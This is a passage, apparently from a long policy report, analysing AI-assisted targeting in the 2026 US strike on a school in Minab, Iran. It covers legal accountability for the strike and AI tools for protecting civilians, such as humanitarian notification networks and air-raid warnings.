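US forces used Maven from the start of the campaign, and Hudson writes that it supported almost all US strikes in Iran. This does not establish what Maven did with the school.

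In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people rather than AI, because the military made little use of AI for fixed, long-known targets like the base. In September, after officials had described the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry to the press, new accounts gave AI a larger part. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists outdated intelligence, stale satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting as contributing causes. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds the reduction in civilian harm staff. Its headline goes well beyond its summary, which lists Palantir's system as one of several causes. In October, EconoTimes cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

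Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but a human had probably made the final decision. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the AI systems in the war largely did what they were programmed to do, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

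Most of these accounts could be true together. Maven may have taken the old entry from the target database, ranked it and shown it to an officer as a recommendation. It would then have recommended a school without misreading any data, and the original mistake would still be human. None of the accounts describes software that misidentified the school as a naval building from an image.

"Reliance on AI" could also mean that officers skipped a check because they trusted the software's list, or that the software let them prepare more targets than they could check. The remedy depends on which of these happened. If Maven passed on an old label, engineers need to connect the databases. If officers trusted the list too much, the military needs different training and a rule about who must recheck it. If there were too many targets to check, commanders need to approve fewer per day.

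### Would better software or more staff have caught it?

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. This check seems easy and sensible, and the case is a strong reason to build it.

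The United States did have the information. An analyst had written it down, and one of CNN's sources said a separate surveillance tool had also picked up the changes. Neither finding reached the target database. Any tool that relied on that database would have repeated the error, whether it summarised documents, estimated collateral damage or assessed civilian life in the area. To catch the error, a better tool would have needed access to other records, and someone would have needed the authority to take the school off the list when the records disagreed.

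Former members of the programme think they could have been those people. They told ProPublica that they would have mapped civilian life around the likely targets and updated the no-strike list, starting months before the war, when the orders to plan for it probably went out. It is not publicly known whether the school was on that list.

Suppose, for illustration, that one person can check ten targets a day. A team of ten could check 1,000 targets in ten working days, which fits easily into months of planning. One person would need 100 working days, or about five months, and might not finish in time.

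Central Command had its full team in 2024, yet the building stayed wrongly listed in the database as a military target. The team may never have looked at it, because no strike on Minab was imminent. The inquiry reportedly lists the reduced staffing as a contributing cause, and more staff would plausibly have prevented the strike, but that depends on what they would have done.

The Minab case therefore supports the reformers more than those who would rely on software alone. Commanders could bypass the existing warning, there was no way to enter the existing correction into the database, and the department had just lost many of the people whose job was to notice both. The case also gives the sceptics some support, because "stale data" accurately describes the error but leaves out the decision to attack so much so quickly. The Decoder notes that the Pentagon announced a new initiative on AI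 agents after the failures became public.

One strike can't show how often such mistakes happen, or whether they became more common after the cuts. The same reviewers, databases and software may have kept other schools off the list, and there would be no strike to reveal those cases. Besides cutting staff, the administration lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and widened the categories of target, according to ProPublica, and it used force more often. In Somalia, US forces carried out 21 strikes in 2024 and at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term. Reported deaths, which include fighters, rose from 189 to as many as 359, while deaths per strike fell from nine to about three. Nobody could attribute either change to the smaller staff or to Maven.

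The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing the inquiry, especially if it includes what Maven displayed about the school and who had the power to hold the strike. It would be even more useful to know how many other first-day targets carried the warning about old intelligence, and how many of those turned out to be wrong. Those counts would show whether Minab was a rare failure or whether similar ones went unnoticed.

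## Can anyone be held responsible when AI helped choose the target?

Targeting software can make a mistake easier to trace, because it can record what it showed an officer, when, and what the officer did next. But it can also make responsibility harder to assign, because it divides one decision among many people. An analyst labels a building, a company writes the program that ranks it, a planner chooses which databases the program uses, an officer approves the recommendation, and a ship's crew fires. Each may have done a small job reasonably well, and nobody is held responsible for the result.

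Drinkall calls this problem a "responsibility gap" and wants legal rules that divide responsibility between operators and designers. In *The Iranian School Strike*, Rona (2026) adds that "the diffusion of responsibility is, itself, a risk factor," because people who are hard to hold accountable for mistakes have less reason to avoid them.

Armies spread responsibility this widely before they had AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map, and the school in Minab had the wrong label in a database older than Maven. How much AI adds to the problem depends on what each legal route requires someone to prove.

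### The state's duty to take precautions

A state can break the duty to verify its targets without anyone intending harm, so this is the easiest breach to establish. Rona, a law professor, thinks the Minab strike almost certainly broke it, because looking at the site would have shown it was a school. Orenstein reaches the same conclusion in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, arguing that relying on years-old data about a fixed building, visible in public satellite images, is hard to reconcile with doing "everything feasible". Kumar (2026) reports in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that more than 100 US-based international law specialists also called the strike a likely violation.

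Orenstein and Rona disagree about the rule of distinction. Orenstein considers the obligation objective, so the target must actually be military, and a negligent belief that it is doesn't make the strike lawful. Rona doubts that the attackers broke this rule if they honestly mistook the school for part of the base. American doctrine accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith, so the question is again whether the checks were reasonable. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, points out that since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has described a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. That narrows the old dispute between the United States and its allies over doubtful targets.

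Software can make the duty to verify targets more demanding. Marta Bo, a researcher interviewed for the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), says platforms like Maven let planners choose which data to use, flag how old the data are and prompt further checks. If planners fed such a system old data and configured it badly, Bo would count that as a breach in itself. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) extends the duty to verifying the reliability of the AI system.

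*AI, international law, and the Minab test*, an article on Justice Info, also faults Iran for putting a school beside a working naval base. Iran had duties towards those children too, but one side's failure to protect civilians doesn't release the other from its own obligations.

A state can be legally responsible without ever facing a body that can make it provide compensation or other amends. Rona lists the bodies that could order the United States to do so, including the UN Security Council and the International Court of Justice. But the United States has a veto in the Council, and the Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

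### When a mistake becomes a war crime

To prove a war crime, a prosecutor has to show what a particular person knew and intended. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects only when the person is "intentionally directing attacks" against them. An officer who mistakes a school for a naval building doesn't intend to attack a civilian object. Rona, who helped draft the detailed definitions of the Statute's crimes, recalls that the drafters left out the failure to take precautions because they thought the standard too vague for criminal law.

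Much of the disagreement is about recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. An officer who approves a strike despite seeing a warning that the satellite image is seven years old may be reckless, while one who never thinks to ask how old the image is is negligent. Kumar cites the ICRC's study of customary law and a 2003 judgment by the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, both of which treat reckless attacks on civilians as wilful. By contrast, after the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military said that "war crimes" usually means intentional acts, although it found that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict.

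In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission on Iran took the broader view. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States struck the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

| Analysis | Did the strike break IHL? | Was it a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Orenstein | Yes: distinction and precautions | Not on the known facts, since nobody seems to have known it was a school |
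| *AI, international law, and the Minab test* | Yes | No: neither errors nor failed precautions are international crimes |
| Rona, March 2026 | Almost certainly: precautions | Doubtful under international law; yes under US law |
| Kumar | Probably: precautions | Yes, if those responsible were reckless enough |
| Asser Institute | Yes: precautions | Probably: the failure was gross enough to suggest intent or recklessness |
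| UN mission | Yes: an indiscriminate attack | Yes: the United States acted recklessly |

Bo argues that the failure was so obvious that it would be hard to claim the targeting staff hadn't at least accepted the risk. That inference seems hasty. A gross failure can be evidence of recklessness, but large organisations also fail badly because nobody was thinking about the risk.

The UN mission's finding has also drawn criticism. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) calls the mission's war crimes analysis unconvincing. The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, while American press accounts describe an old database entry. Both accounts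 could be true, but they point to different people and different failures.

A harder problem is that the mission attributed awareness of the risk to "the US", whereas a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was aware of it. It couldn't convict anyone by combining the knowledge of the analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 with the decision of the officials who went ahead in 2026.

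Targeting at scale makes this worse. In an invented example, a force has 300 buildings with outdated records on its target list, and 1 per cent of such buildings have since become schools, clinics or homes. An officer who approves one strike takes a 1 per cent risk of hitting a civilian building, which many people would not call reckless in a war. If the errors are independent, a commander who approves all 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one, and should expect to hit three. Any recklessness lies in approving the whole list, but a war crimes case usually concerns one attack. The general warnings about old intelligence that commanders reportedly bypassed in Iran fit this pattern.

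American law offers another way to hold people responsible, though Rona and Orenstein read it differently. Orenstein describes the federal War Crimes Act as covering murder, mutilation and intentional serious injury, with an exception for collateral damage. Rona notes that the Act also incorporates an article of the 1907 Hague rules, under which attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. Rona would include schools, and concludes that failing to take precautions can be a crime under American law. The Act does incorporate that article, but the article doesn't list schools, and it also calls on defenders to mark protected buildings with visible signs.

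Even a strong case may be hard to bring to court, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. Rona expects no prosecution under the present US administration, but notes that a later administration could bring charges because the War Crimes Act sets no time limit when victims died. Other countries might also try suspects who travel there.

### Commanders and "digital subordinates"

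Command responsibility allows a court to convict a commander for crimes that subordinates committed. Under the Rome Statute, it applies to military commanders who failed to prevent or punish crimes they knew or should have known about. Rona assumes this test. Orenstein describes a stricter one, under which the commander must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information, but the Statute applies that test to civilian superiors.

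Even under the lower standard, the main obstacle is that subordinates must have committed a crime. If the staff who prepared the Minab strike made an honest mistake, the commander had no crime to prevent. Software makes this obstacle bigger, because a program has no intentions and can't commit a crime.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose that courts treat an AI system as a "digital subordinate", so that a commander would be responsible for its output much as for the conduct of troops. They would also extend the concept of a commander to include developers, procurement officers and operators. They think judges can do this by adapting existing law, without a new treaty, and they prefer this approach to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

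The proposal addresses a real weakness in the law, since a commander shouldn't escape blame by giving a machine work that staff used to do. But it's unclear what the program's crime would be. A human analyst who innocently passes on an old label commits no crime, and it would be odd if doing the same thing became a crime because Maven did it. Commanders can switch a program off or have it corrected, which resembles prevention, but they can't punish it. The proposal fits developers less well, because most have no say over how an army uses their program on a given day.

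Scharf and Bazzy's other idea seems stronger because it bases liability on what a person knew. They would hold people liable as accessories for knowingly relying on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. For example, a commander could be liable if they had seen tests in which the software confused aid convoys with military ones, and used it on convoys anyway without further checks. A court would still have to ask what the commander would have used instead, because relying on the software makes unlawful outcomes less likely if tired analysts make more mistakes than it does.

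### Military discipline

Orenstein thinks the most realistic charge for Minab is dereliction of duty, an offence under Article 92 of the US military code. A prosecutor would have to show that someone had a duty, such as keeping a target record current, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it. The prosecutor would not have to show that anyone intended to hit a school.

The article covers only service members, so it doesn't apply to a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, an engineer at Palantir or the defence secretary. It also requires an individual with a clear duty, but Orenstein describes the failure as largely systemic. For example, a military lawyer who reviewed the strike using the agency's outdated label would have found nothing wrong. If several people could have checked the building, each can say it was someone else's job.

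Rona expects the people who set the policies to be at greater risk of prosecution than those who carried out the attack. Officers further down can argue that they followed orders, unless they knew the orders were unlawful or the orders were manifestly unlawful. Hegseth's remarks about "stupid rules of engagement" might become evidence, but only if a prosecutor could connect them to changes that led to the strike. People at the bottom of the chain could therefore be disciplined and those at the top prosecuted, while the officers in the middle who accepted the software's list might face neither.

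The American record gives little reason to expect either. Kumar finds that inquiries into strikes from Belgrade in 1999 to Baghuz in 2019 examined rules of engagement but did not investigate the strikes as possible war crimes, and that the department disciplined personnel in only a few cases. The military code contains no specific war crimes, so prosecutors have to use ordinary offences such as murder. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer whom Kumar quotes, compares using them in targeting cases to forcing "a square peg through a round hole".

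### The companies that make the software

A maker's responsibility depends partly on who configured the product. According to Bo, military planners choose the data that a targeting platform uses. After a mistake, the company can blame the customer's settings while the customer blames the company's software. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault in Minab, which may be correct if Maven faithfully displayed a wrong label. Even so, a careful designer might not have let a label that old appear without a prominent warning.

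American courts are not a promising place to seek accountability for AI-assisted targeting. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from design-defect claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company had warned of dangers it knew about. The last condition gives a company that knows its model performs badly in snow or on aid convoys a legal reason to tell the military, and the warning would later help show what commanders knew.

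Rona contrasts the military with makers of self-driving cars, who face regulators, lawsuits and customers who can buy another car. The military decides what its systems learn from and is largely insulated from outside regulation, so Rona infers that it has an incentive to build AI that "errs on the side of targetability". This is plausible, but it is a prediction based on incentives, and armies also have reasons to avoid wasting missiles on schools.

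### Payment to victims

After some strikes, the United States has made *ex gratia* payments, which are voluntary and admit no wrongdoing. Families can receive them without a trial, but Kumar argues that they don't meet international standards. A government that has broken the laws of war owes full reparation, which includes compensation and rehabilitation.

Crootof's proposal to compensate civilians for accidents in war would suit cases like Minab especially well. The family of a dead child wouldn't have to prove whether an analyst, an officer or a program made the mistake, only that the attack caused the death. Even if 50 people and three companies shared responsibility, the claim would stand, because the state would pay for all of them. Scharf and Bazzy's preference for fault-based rules doesn't count against this proposal, because they are writing about criminal punishment. Making a government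 pay without proof of fault is much easier to justify than imprisoning someone without it.

Compensation alone may not change how an army behaves. In Walsh and Schulzke's experiment, Americans who read about a drone strike suggested paying each victim's family about $30,000. At that rate, payments for the 157 deaths the UN mission counted in Minab would total about $4.7 million, a small sum for an air campaign. Governments might find it cheaper to pay than to check their targets. The scheme would do more to prevent mistakes if the money came from the budget of the command responsible and each payment led to a published finding on the cause.

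States have reason to resist a compensation scheme. An army that makes 13,000 strikes would face thousands of possible claims, some of them false and many hard to check in enemy territory. It would also have to pay for harm that IHL permits, unless the scheme covered only mistakes, and then somebody would again have to decide what counts as a mistake.

### Logs and disclosure

The argument that AI can aid accountability depends mostly on logs. Bo recommends recording decisions better, including through audit trails based on blockchain, a kind of shared record that makes later tampering easy to detect. The 2022 American plan also called for such records.

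A good log of the Minab strike could answer several of the questions that divide the lawyers: whether Maven recommended the building, which database the label came from, whether the screen displayed the age of the intelligence, and who approved the target after seeing that screen. According to Orenstein, three missiles hit the school compound in succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room, and the second hit that room. The log could also help show whether the crew had programmed all three missiles in advance, in which case nobody may have had a chance to reconsider. If an officer saw the result of the first and let the others go ahead, the case becomes much more serious.

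Even if nobody tampers with them, logs can show that a warning was on the screen, but not that the officer read it. A language model's summary may also leave no usable record of why the model included one fact and omitted another. Bo warns that this opacity could seriously hamper investigators, and civil society groups argue in a statement published by Amnesty International USA that it could make it impossible to assign responsibility for errors. The groups' claim is too strong for Minab, where the most important facts seem to be a label, a date and an approval, all of which ordinary software can record. It applies better to a system like Lavender, which gives a person a score that no officer can fully explain.

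Officers may dislike logs that can be used as evidence against them, but logs also protect an officer who asked for another check and was overruled. Getting access to the logs is a greater difficulty, because the military holds them and can classify them.

Disclosure would deal with part of that problem. On 10 March a White House spokesperson said the department would release a full report on the school, according to Amnesty International USA. The department had not done so by late November. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the UN mission wrote to Washington three times and got no answer.

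Some secrecy is legitimate, because details of a targeting system could help an enemy evade it. But a government could say whether software proposed the target, how old the newest image was, and whether a person examined the underlying intelligence, without telling an enemy much. Those three facts would have settled most of the public argument about AI's part in Minab. In *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Trumbull (2026) cautions that this body of law can't give the public the clarity it wants immediately after civilians die. Legal conclusions may have to wait, but a government could release these basic facts sooner.

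### Who should investigate

Under customary law, states must investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed. The Pentagon assigned the Minab inquiry to a general from outside the chain of command involved. An unnamed official quoted by Kumar said it would determine "not if this happened, but how". The military is still investigating itself, and Kumar argues that its inquiry can't replace a criminal investigation or reparation. The UN human rights chief and several UN experts have called for an independent investigation. The fact-finding mission is independent, but it can't bring criminal cases, as Channel NewsAsia's report on its findings (2026) notes, and the United States didn't cooperate with it.

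Air accident investigation is another model. Under the international rules for civil aviation, its only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and it doesn't assign blame or liability. Investigators have access to the wreckage and the flight recorders, and they publish their findings with recommendations. A similar body for targeting could have asked why the analyst's 2019 note never reached the target database, and how many other entries had the same problem.

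Under this model, witnesses speak more freely because their statements can't convict them, but families might learn exactly how their children died and see nobody punished. Aviation handles this problem by keeping the safety inquiry separate from any prosecution. The U.S. Air Force already does something similar when its own aircraft crash, with a confidential safety investigation and a second inquiry whose report it can publish. It could use the same procedure for strikes on civilians if it accepted that they deserve the same treatment as a lost aircraft.

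The demand for an outside body is harder to meet, because that body would need access to secret intelligence during a war. A more modest option would be to give the job to a permanent, security-cleared office that reports to the legislature. This office would be less independent than a UN inquiry but much more likely to see the logs.

### Legal review and the talks at the United Nations

States that have joined the First Additional Protocol must check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be lawful before they use it. This works reasonably well for a shell, which stays the same after the review. Targeting software changes with every update, and armies may put it to new uses, as happened with Maven. When the Pentagon replaced Claude with models from other companies, for example, commanders would have learned little about the new models' behaviour from an earlier review of Maven.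 Assaad and Dorsey therefore want legal and technical safeguards throughout a system's design and use.

People who want speed resist legal reviews of every update. Hegseth has promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, and a full review each time could delay an improvement by months. A workable compromise would be to repeat a fixed set of tests after each update and reopen the legal review only when results get worse or the military wants to use the system for something new.

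International rules could require such reviews, but much of the UN's work has dealt with fully autonomous weapons. Scharf and Bazzy complain that its expert groups have focused narrowly on outlawing these weapons, while the systems already in use mostly advise people. The process under General Assembly resolution 80/58 concerns AI in the military domain more broadly, so it could cover software like Maven and Lavender. Even if states reached an agreement there, each would still be responsible for investigating its own forces.

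### Why an army might prefer not to count

Systematic records of civilian harm would support every other remedy. Reviewers could use them to decide which software to retest, investigators could see which failures recur, and families would have a place to report a death. The United States stopped funding the database that was meant to hold these records.

Such records also have a legal effect that may make governments wary of them. If a command's own figures show that 3 in every 100 strikes based on old imagery hit civilians, its officers can no longer say they were unaware of the risk, and their conduct starts to look reckless rather than negligent. A force that keeps no such records has an easier defence, although it may well be doing more harm.

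Lawmakers could remove this advantage by treating the failure to count as a breach in itself. The duty of constant care gives them a basis for this, and Kumar argues that dismantling the staff and procedures that protect civilians could be evidence of recklessness. Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, whom Kumar cites, argue similarly that many "mistakes" in war result from identifiable and predictable failures of the system. On that view, a commander who chose not to find out how often the system fails would have a weak excuse when it failed again.

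## Can AI help civilians without serving an attack?

Aid organisations often voluntarily tell warring parties where their offices, warehouses and convoys are so that nobody hits them by mistake, a practice called humanitarian notification. The UN has coordinated such a system in Syria since 2014, according to Chatham House. AI could make notification faster and more reliable. It can also help civilians with no army involved, for example by warning a town of an air raid. But an attacker can exploit much of the same information, even though these uses seem to protect people without helping anyone choose a target.

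### How the PAUSE network would work

In their paper on the MinAI safety net, Devitt and colleagues mainly propose a communications network called Protected Assurance Understanding Situation and Entities (PAUSE). It is meant to improve awareness of protected people and places, and it leaves intent and capability to the armies that use it.

Suppose shelling forces a clinic to move into the basement of a shop. The aid group that runs the clinic reports the new address. Residents might also send messages or photographs, and software might spot a red cross in drone footage. Reporting could endanger residents, so Devitt and colleagues suggest that the network may need to anonymize the messages they send.

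The army then has to decide how much to trust the reports. Devitt and colleagues point to a scheme called TIDY, which gives less weight to sources with a poor record and groups sources that share traits such as employer, nationality or location. It samples from different groups so that copies of the same story aren't counted as independent reports.

Reports from independent sources can greatly increase confidence that a clinic is present. In an invented example, the odds of there being a clinic start even, and each source reports one 70 per cent of the time when it is there and 30 per cent of the time when it isn't. One report makes the clinic 70 per cent likely, and three independent reports make it about 93 per cent likely. A hundred reports copied from the same person leave it at 70 per cent.

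The reports use a common format called Whiteflag, an open standard that one of the paper's co-authors helped to develop. It provides digital versions of physical signs and signals, so a sender can mark a hospital, warn of a minefield or ask for a ceasefire. The sender can encrypt a message so that only chosen parties can read it. Tests in 2018 put Whiteflag at level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, meaning it worked but still needed operational trials.

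A blockchain stores the messages, and many participants keep a copy. An army that bombed the clinic couldn't quietly delete the clinic's message, because the other copies would still contain it. If communications fail, each copy preserves what its owner knew at the time and updates later. Devitt and colleagues also want undeniable proof that the army received the message.

A ledger stores false reports as well as true ones, though, and proof that headquarters received a message doesn't prove that the pilot did. Each army would also set its own threshold for holding fire. Devitt and colleagues suggest that contradictory reports could prompt an army to look more closely, for example with a drone.

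### The American system and what became of it

The United States began work on something similar in 2020. *Improving Protection of Humanitarian Organizations in Armed Conflict* (Lewis, 2022) describes a prototype notification system that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed for USAID, the government's development agency, with support from CNA and Stanford University. Existing systems differed from war to war, and aid groups often didn't know whether the military had received their reports or believed them. The prototype let aid groups choose who received a report and ask for confirmation.

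Lewis also proposes that aid groups and militaries meet regularly to review a few simple figures: the share of messages the military acknowledged, how long it took to reply, and how many participants were attacked or harassed anyway. They would then have a running count for notification, like the kind that made the Afghan reforms possible.

By 2023, CNA was describing a broader Human Security Information System (HSIS), which USAID was also leading. It would cover medical facilities, heritage sites and critical infrastructure as well as aid groups. It would send the data directly to military systems over links such as Link 16, a tactical data network. Staff could use it to keep no-strike lists current. They could also include aid organisations in a pattern-of-life analysis, which might have helped in Kabul.

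A Stanford Law School team finished work on the prototype in January 2023 and sent USAID a guidebook, according to the school's page *Humanitarian Notification Systems*. The page still describes the benefits as dependent on adoption. Two years later, the Trump administration dismantled USAID. By July 2025, a humanitarian staff of more than 1,000 had shrunk to about 50 inside the State Department, according to CSIS, a Washington research institute. In March 2026, the department announced a new humanitarian bureau with more than 200 direct employees, about a third of the equivalent staff at USAID, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Reorganizes Foreign Aid at Fraction of USAID's Size* (2026).

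It is unclear whether anyone took over HSIS or whether any military ever used it. If nobody took it over, American forces lost a planned source of information about civilian sites around the time the Army stopped paying for the database of civilian harm.

A separate proposal from 2023 would connect aid groups directly to the AI that armies use for surveillance. An aid group would submit the position of a field hospital through a secure interface, and the software would compare it with satellite images, public photographs and the locations of intercepted phone calls. The group would then learn whether the position had been confirmed. This could catch wrong coordinates much faster than an analyst reading emails. It would also let one side in the war watch the hospital more closely, and software that matches phone calls to a hospital could help identify its patients.

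### Hospitals the attackers knew about

All of these designs will work only if better information prevents attacks. Three strikes on medical sites that Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran or supported are a hard test of this, because MSF had shared the location each time. The table draws on US Central Command's (CENTCOM) *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, Lewis's account of Taiz, and MSF's *Saudi-Led Airstrike on Abs Hospital Cannot be Justified as Unintentional Error*. The Saudi-led coalition carried out the strikes in Taiz and Abs, both in Yemen.

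| | Kunduz, Afghanistan, October 2015 | Taiz, Yemen, December 2015 | Abs, Yemen, August 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker had | Correct coordinates, entered on the no-strike list | Coordinates, entered on the no-strike list | Coordinates, last sent five days earlier |
| Marking | No red cross or red crescent readily visible at night | Logo on the roof | Logo of two by five metres on the roof, according to MSF |
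| Contact during the attack | MSF called 11 minutes after the firing began | MSF called while bombs were falling nearby | None before the bomb hit |
| Deaths | 30 by the US inquiry, 42 by MSF's later count | 1 | 19 by MSF's count, 7 by the coalition's |

The figure for Taiz comes from MSF, which counted 20 deaths in the two Yemeni strikes together.

In Kunduz, the crew of an American gunship meant to hit a building about 400 metres from the one it attacked. The crew began firing at 2.08 a.m., and MSF started calling US officials at about 2.19. The firing continued until about 2.38, so nearly two thirds of the attack took place after the first warning. Lewis writes that MSF had several phone numbers for the military, but they were for the wrong contacts, so the message had to pass through several levels of command.

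This is the strongest argument for a network like PAUSE. A distress signal that appeared directly on the gunship's screen might have stopped the attack soon after 2.19, and a map of protected sites might have prevented it. But the signal would need a working connection to the aircraft. CENTCOM (2016) reports that the military instead began loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off so that crews would depend less on communications in the air. It also gave MSF's leaders the details they needed to contact the command centre directly. An aircraft could carry a copy of the list that updates whenever it has a connection.

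The strike in Abs is harder to classify. According to Fox News, the coalition's investigators said a warplane had bombed a meeting of rebel leaders and then followed a car towards the hospital, which they said had no clear markings. They called the strike an accident. MSF replied that the car was carrying at least one injured patient, had driven more than ten kilometres through unpopulated areas, and had been standing outside the emergency room for several minutes. According to MSF's internal investigation, the car arrived at about 3.35 p.m. and the bomb fell at about 3.40.

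A map with the hospital marked on it could have saved 19 people if the crew didn't know where the car had stopped, but no alert would have helped if the people directing the strike knew and went ahead. MSF says the attack resulted from disregard for hospitals, not from an error. Outsiders can't settle what the crew or its commanders knew, but the coalition's record supports MSF's wider complaint. The Taiz attack was at least the twentieth air strike on a health facility, and MSF had sent the coordinates of Abs at least every three months for a year. A better way of sending the same coordinates will do little if an army keeps hitting places already on its list, because the problem is how it uses the list.

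Other improvements are cheaper. Infrared sensors can fail to detect the colour of a red cross. In Iraq in 2003, they also failed to detect the orange panels that marked American forces' own vehicles, and the solution was to use panels that show up on several kinds of sensor. In *Protecting Medical Care in Conflict*, Lewis (2019) suggests giving similar panels to aid groups. He also notes that many military displays show friendly forces and threats, but that armies often don't require them to show hospitals.

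### When notification becomes a danger

An army that wants to hit hospitals can use notifications of their locations as a target list. Lewis judges that dozens of Syrian and Russian air strikes on medical facilities in Syria appear to have been deliberate or reckless. The *Aid Worker Security Report* (2022) finds that aid agencies are increasingly reluctant to share their locations because they fear strikes by "military actors acting in bad faith".

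Encryption doesn't solve this. It stops outsiders from reading a message, but the army most able to bomb a clinic has to know where the clinic is to avoid hitting it.

Even a small chance that an army is acting in bad faith can make silence safer for a hidden clinic. In an invented example, an army acting in good faith has a 4 per cent chance each year of striking the clinic by mistake, and notification halves that to 2 per cent. An army acting in bad faith has a 5 per cent chance of finding and hitting the clinic without help, but a 30 per cent chance once it has the address. Notification therefore lowers the risk by two percentage points if the army is acting in good faith, but raises it by 25 if it is not. If the clinic's staff think there is more than about a 7 per cent chance of bad faith, they should keep quiet. Notification makes much more sense for a large hospital that everybody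 already knows about, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from the address.

Aid groups can also lose some of their independence. Devitt and colleagues acknowledge that these groups have traditionally avoided sharing communication technology with armies to stay neutral, and none of PAUSE's users is supposed to own it. HSIS was less neutral, because a US government agency led its development and American forces were among its likely users. Its dependence on that agency also made it vulnerable when the government lost interest in the agency.

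Grace (2023), in *When Security Risk Management and Technology Collide*, interviewed aid workers about the UN's system for protecting convoys in Yemen, which handled tens of thousands of sites and movements. Warring parties used it to hold up convoys by delaying their acknowledgements or demanding excessive detail. Some systems elsewhere passed on incorrect coordinates. Still, one aid worker thought the system in Yemen had "probably saved some humanitarian lives" and that some convoys would certainly have been hit without it.

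That belief is plausible, but little research supports it. Bebbington, Fang-Horvath and colleagues (2022), in *Reviewing Guidance and Perspectives on Humanitarian Notification Systems for Deconfliction*, found little evidence-based research on systems that the UN and USAID had managed in 11 emergencies. The figures that Lewis wants militaries and aid groups to discuss would be a start, but researchers would also need to know how often attackers hit comparable sites that had not joined.

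Another danger is that fighters will treat the list as complete. Grace warns that they may wrongly think notification replaces their duty to check a target themselves. Devitt and colleagues hope that PAUSE will become a standard, so that an army would have to justify ignoring it. Such a standard would help registered clinics, but it might make an unregistered one look like a legitimate target. Lewis says that a missing or mistaken report does not reduce the military's responsibility. Convoys are especially vulnerable because they move, and a static no-strike list doesn't include them.

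### Warnings, damage maps, mines and evidence

Civilians can also act on information themselves, without waiting for an army. Hala Systems, a social enterprise, built a system called Sentry that warned people in Syria of air attacks by mobile phone. VentureBeat reports that Sentry served 2.1 million people, issued an average of 140 warnings a day and gave about seven to ten minutes' notice. That is enough time to reach a cellar but not to evacuate a hospital.

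These figures measure Sentry's reach and speed, not how many lives it saved. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare casualties in similar attacks with and without a warning, and to count the false alarms. If each of the 140 warnings reached 10,000 people, for example, the average person would receive one on two days out of three. After many false alarms, people may ignore the next warning.

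Even a warning like this has some military value because fighters in the town can hear it too, so an attacker might try to jam the system or hunt down the people who run it. But in a war like Syria's, warning has an advantage over notification, because nobody needs to tell the attacker where civilians are and a family can act on the warning whatever the pilot intends.

Damage maps made for aid groups can also help an attacker. Software compares images from before and after an attack and marks the buildings that have changed, so that aid groups know where people may need shelter. A military analyst makes the same comparison to decide whether to strike a target again. Aid groups can reduce the risk by publishing totals for each district instead of a map of every building, but rescuers looking for survivors need exact addresses. Devitt and colleagues cite research proposing that AI also search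 social media pictures for people who are injured, trapped or displaced. Relief organisations have been slow to trust such pictures, and a map of where displaced people are sheltering would be at least as sensitive as a list of clinics.

Mine detection raises a different problem, because a missed mine can kill someone who believes the ground is safe. If software found 95 of the 100 mines in a field by searching drone images, a farmer still couldn't plough it safely. But the software could help clearance teams decide which fields to search first. During a war, an army could use the same results to plan an advance through a minefield. That use largely disappears once the fighting ends, so mine clearance after a war is one of the clearest cases of AI that helps civilians without serving an attack.

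Software can also help investigators sort photographs, videos and messages that may show a war crime. It can't protect the people in those pictures, but the prospect of a trial might restrain some later attackers. A ledger like the one in PAUSE could prove that a commander's headquarters had a hospital's coordinates, so the headquarters couldn't claim otherwise. The ledger would have settled less in Abs, where the dispute was about why a plane bombed a car outside the emergency room.

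Better software for sorting videos is of little use without people to collect the evidence, keep it for years and take it to court. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported on US plans to eliminate the State Department's Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, which gathered evidence that international institutions use to prosecute war crimes. "I'm watching my entire sector ..." said Nathaniel Raymond, whose research group at Yale had worked under one of the bureau's programmes.

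### Spending on peace instead

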